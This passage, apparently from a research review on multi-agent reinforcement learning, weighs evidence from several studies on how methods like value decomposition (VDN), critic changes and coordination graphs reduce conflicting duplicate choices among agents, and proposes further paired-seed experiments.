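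The comparison between VDN and independent Q-learning is closer because Cardei and colleagues ran both with the same code, and tuning gave both the same learning rate and exploration schedule in seven of the nine configurations. The main difference is that VDN trains the sum of the agents' values on the team's reward. VDN left 14% to 78% fewer agents idle across all nine configurations and had fewer conflicts in eight. This is fairly good evidence that value decomposition reduces duplicate choices. VDN can't represent the XOR game exactly, but a learner can avoid many conflicts without the correct value for every joint action.

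The penalty experiment gives the most direct causal evidence, because only the reward changed and the researchers counted conflicts. Lyu and colleagues changed only the critic, and duplicate choices are visible in the Cleaner maze. The LALA experiments also removed one part at a time, but Jin and colleagues measured success and travel time, which reflect conflicts only indirectly. DCG performed similarly to VDN in StarCraft, but this is weaker evidence still, because those battles may contain few conflicts for a coordination graph to resolve.

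*Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (2026) compares five versions of a method, trained on tasks including Spread with 25 seeds each. For every seed, all the versions started with the same weights, which made the comparison more reliable because a lucky starting point couldn't favour one of them.

Cardei and colleagues did not test agents that choose in turn, exchange messages or learn from an advisor. Adding each of these methods to the same learner in STAT, with equal tuning and 25 paired runs, would show how many conflicts each one prevents. Repeating the test without the nearest-agent rule would show how much conflicts matter when the environment doesn't resolve them.
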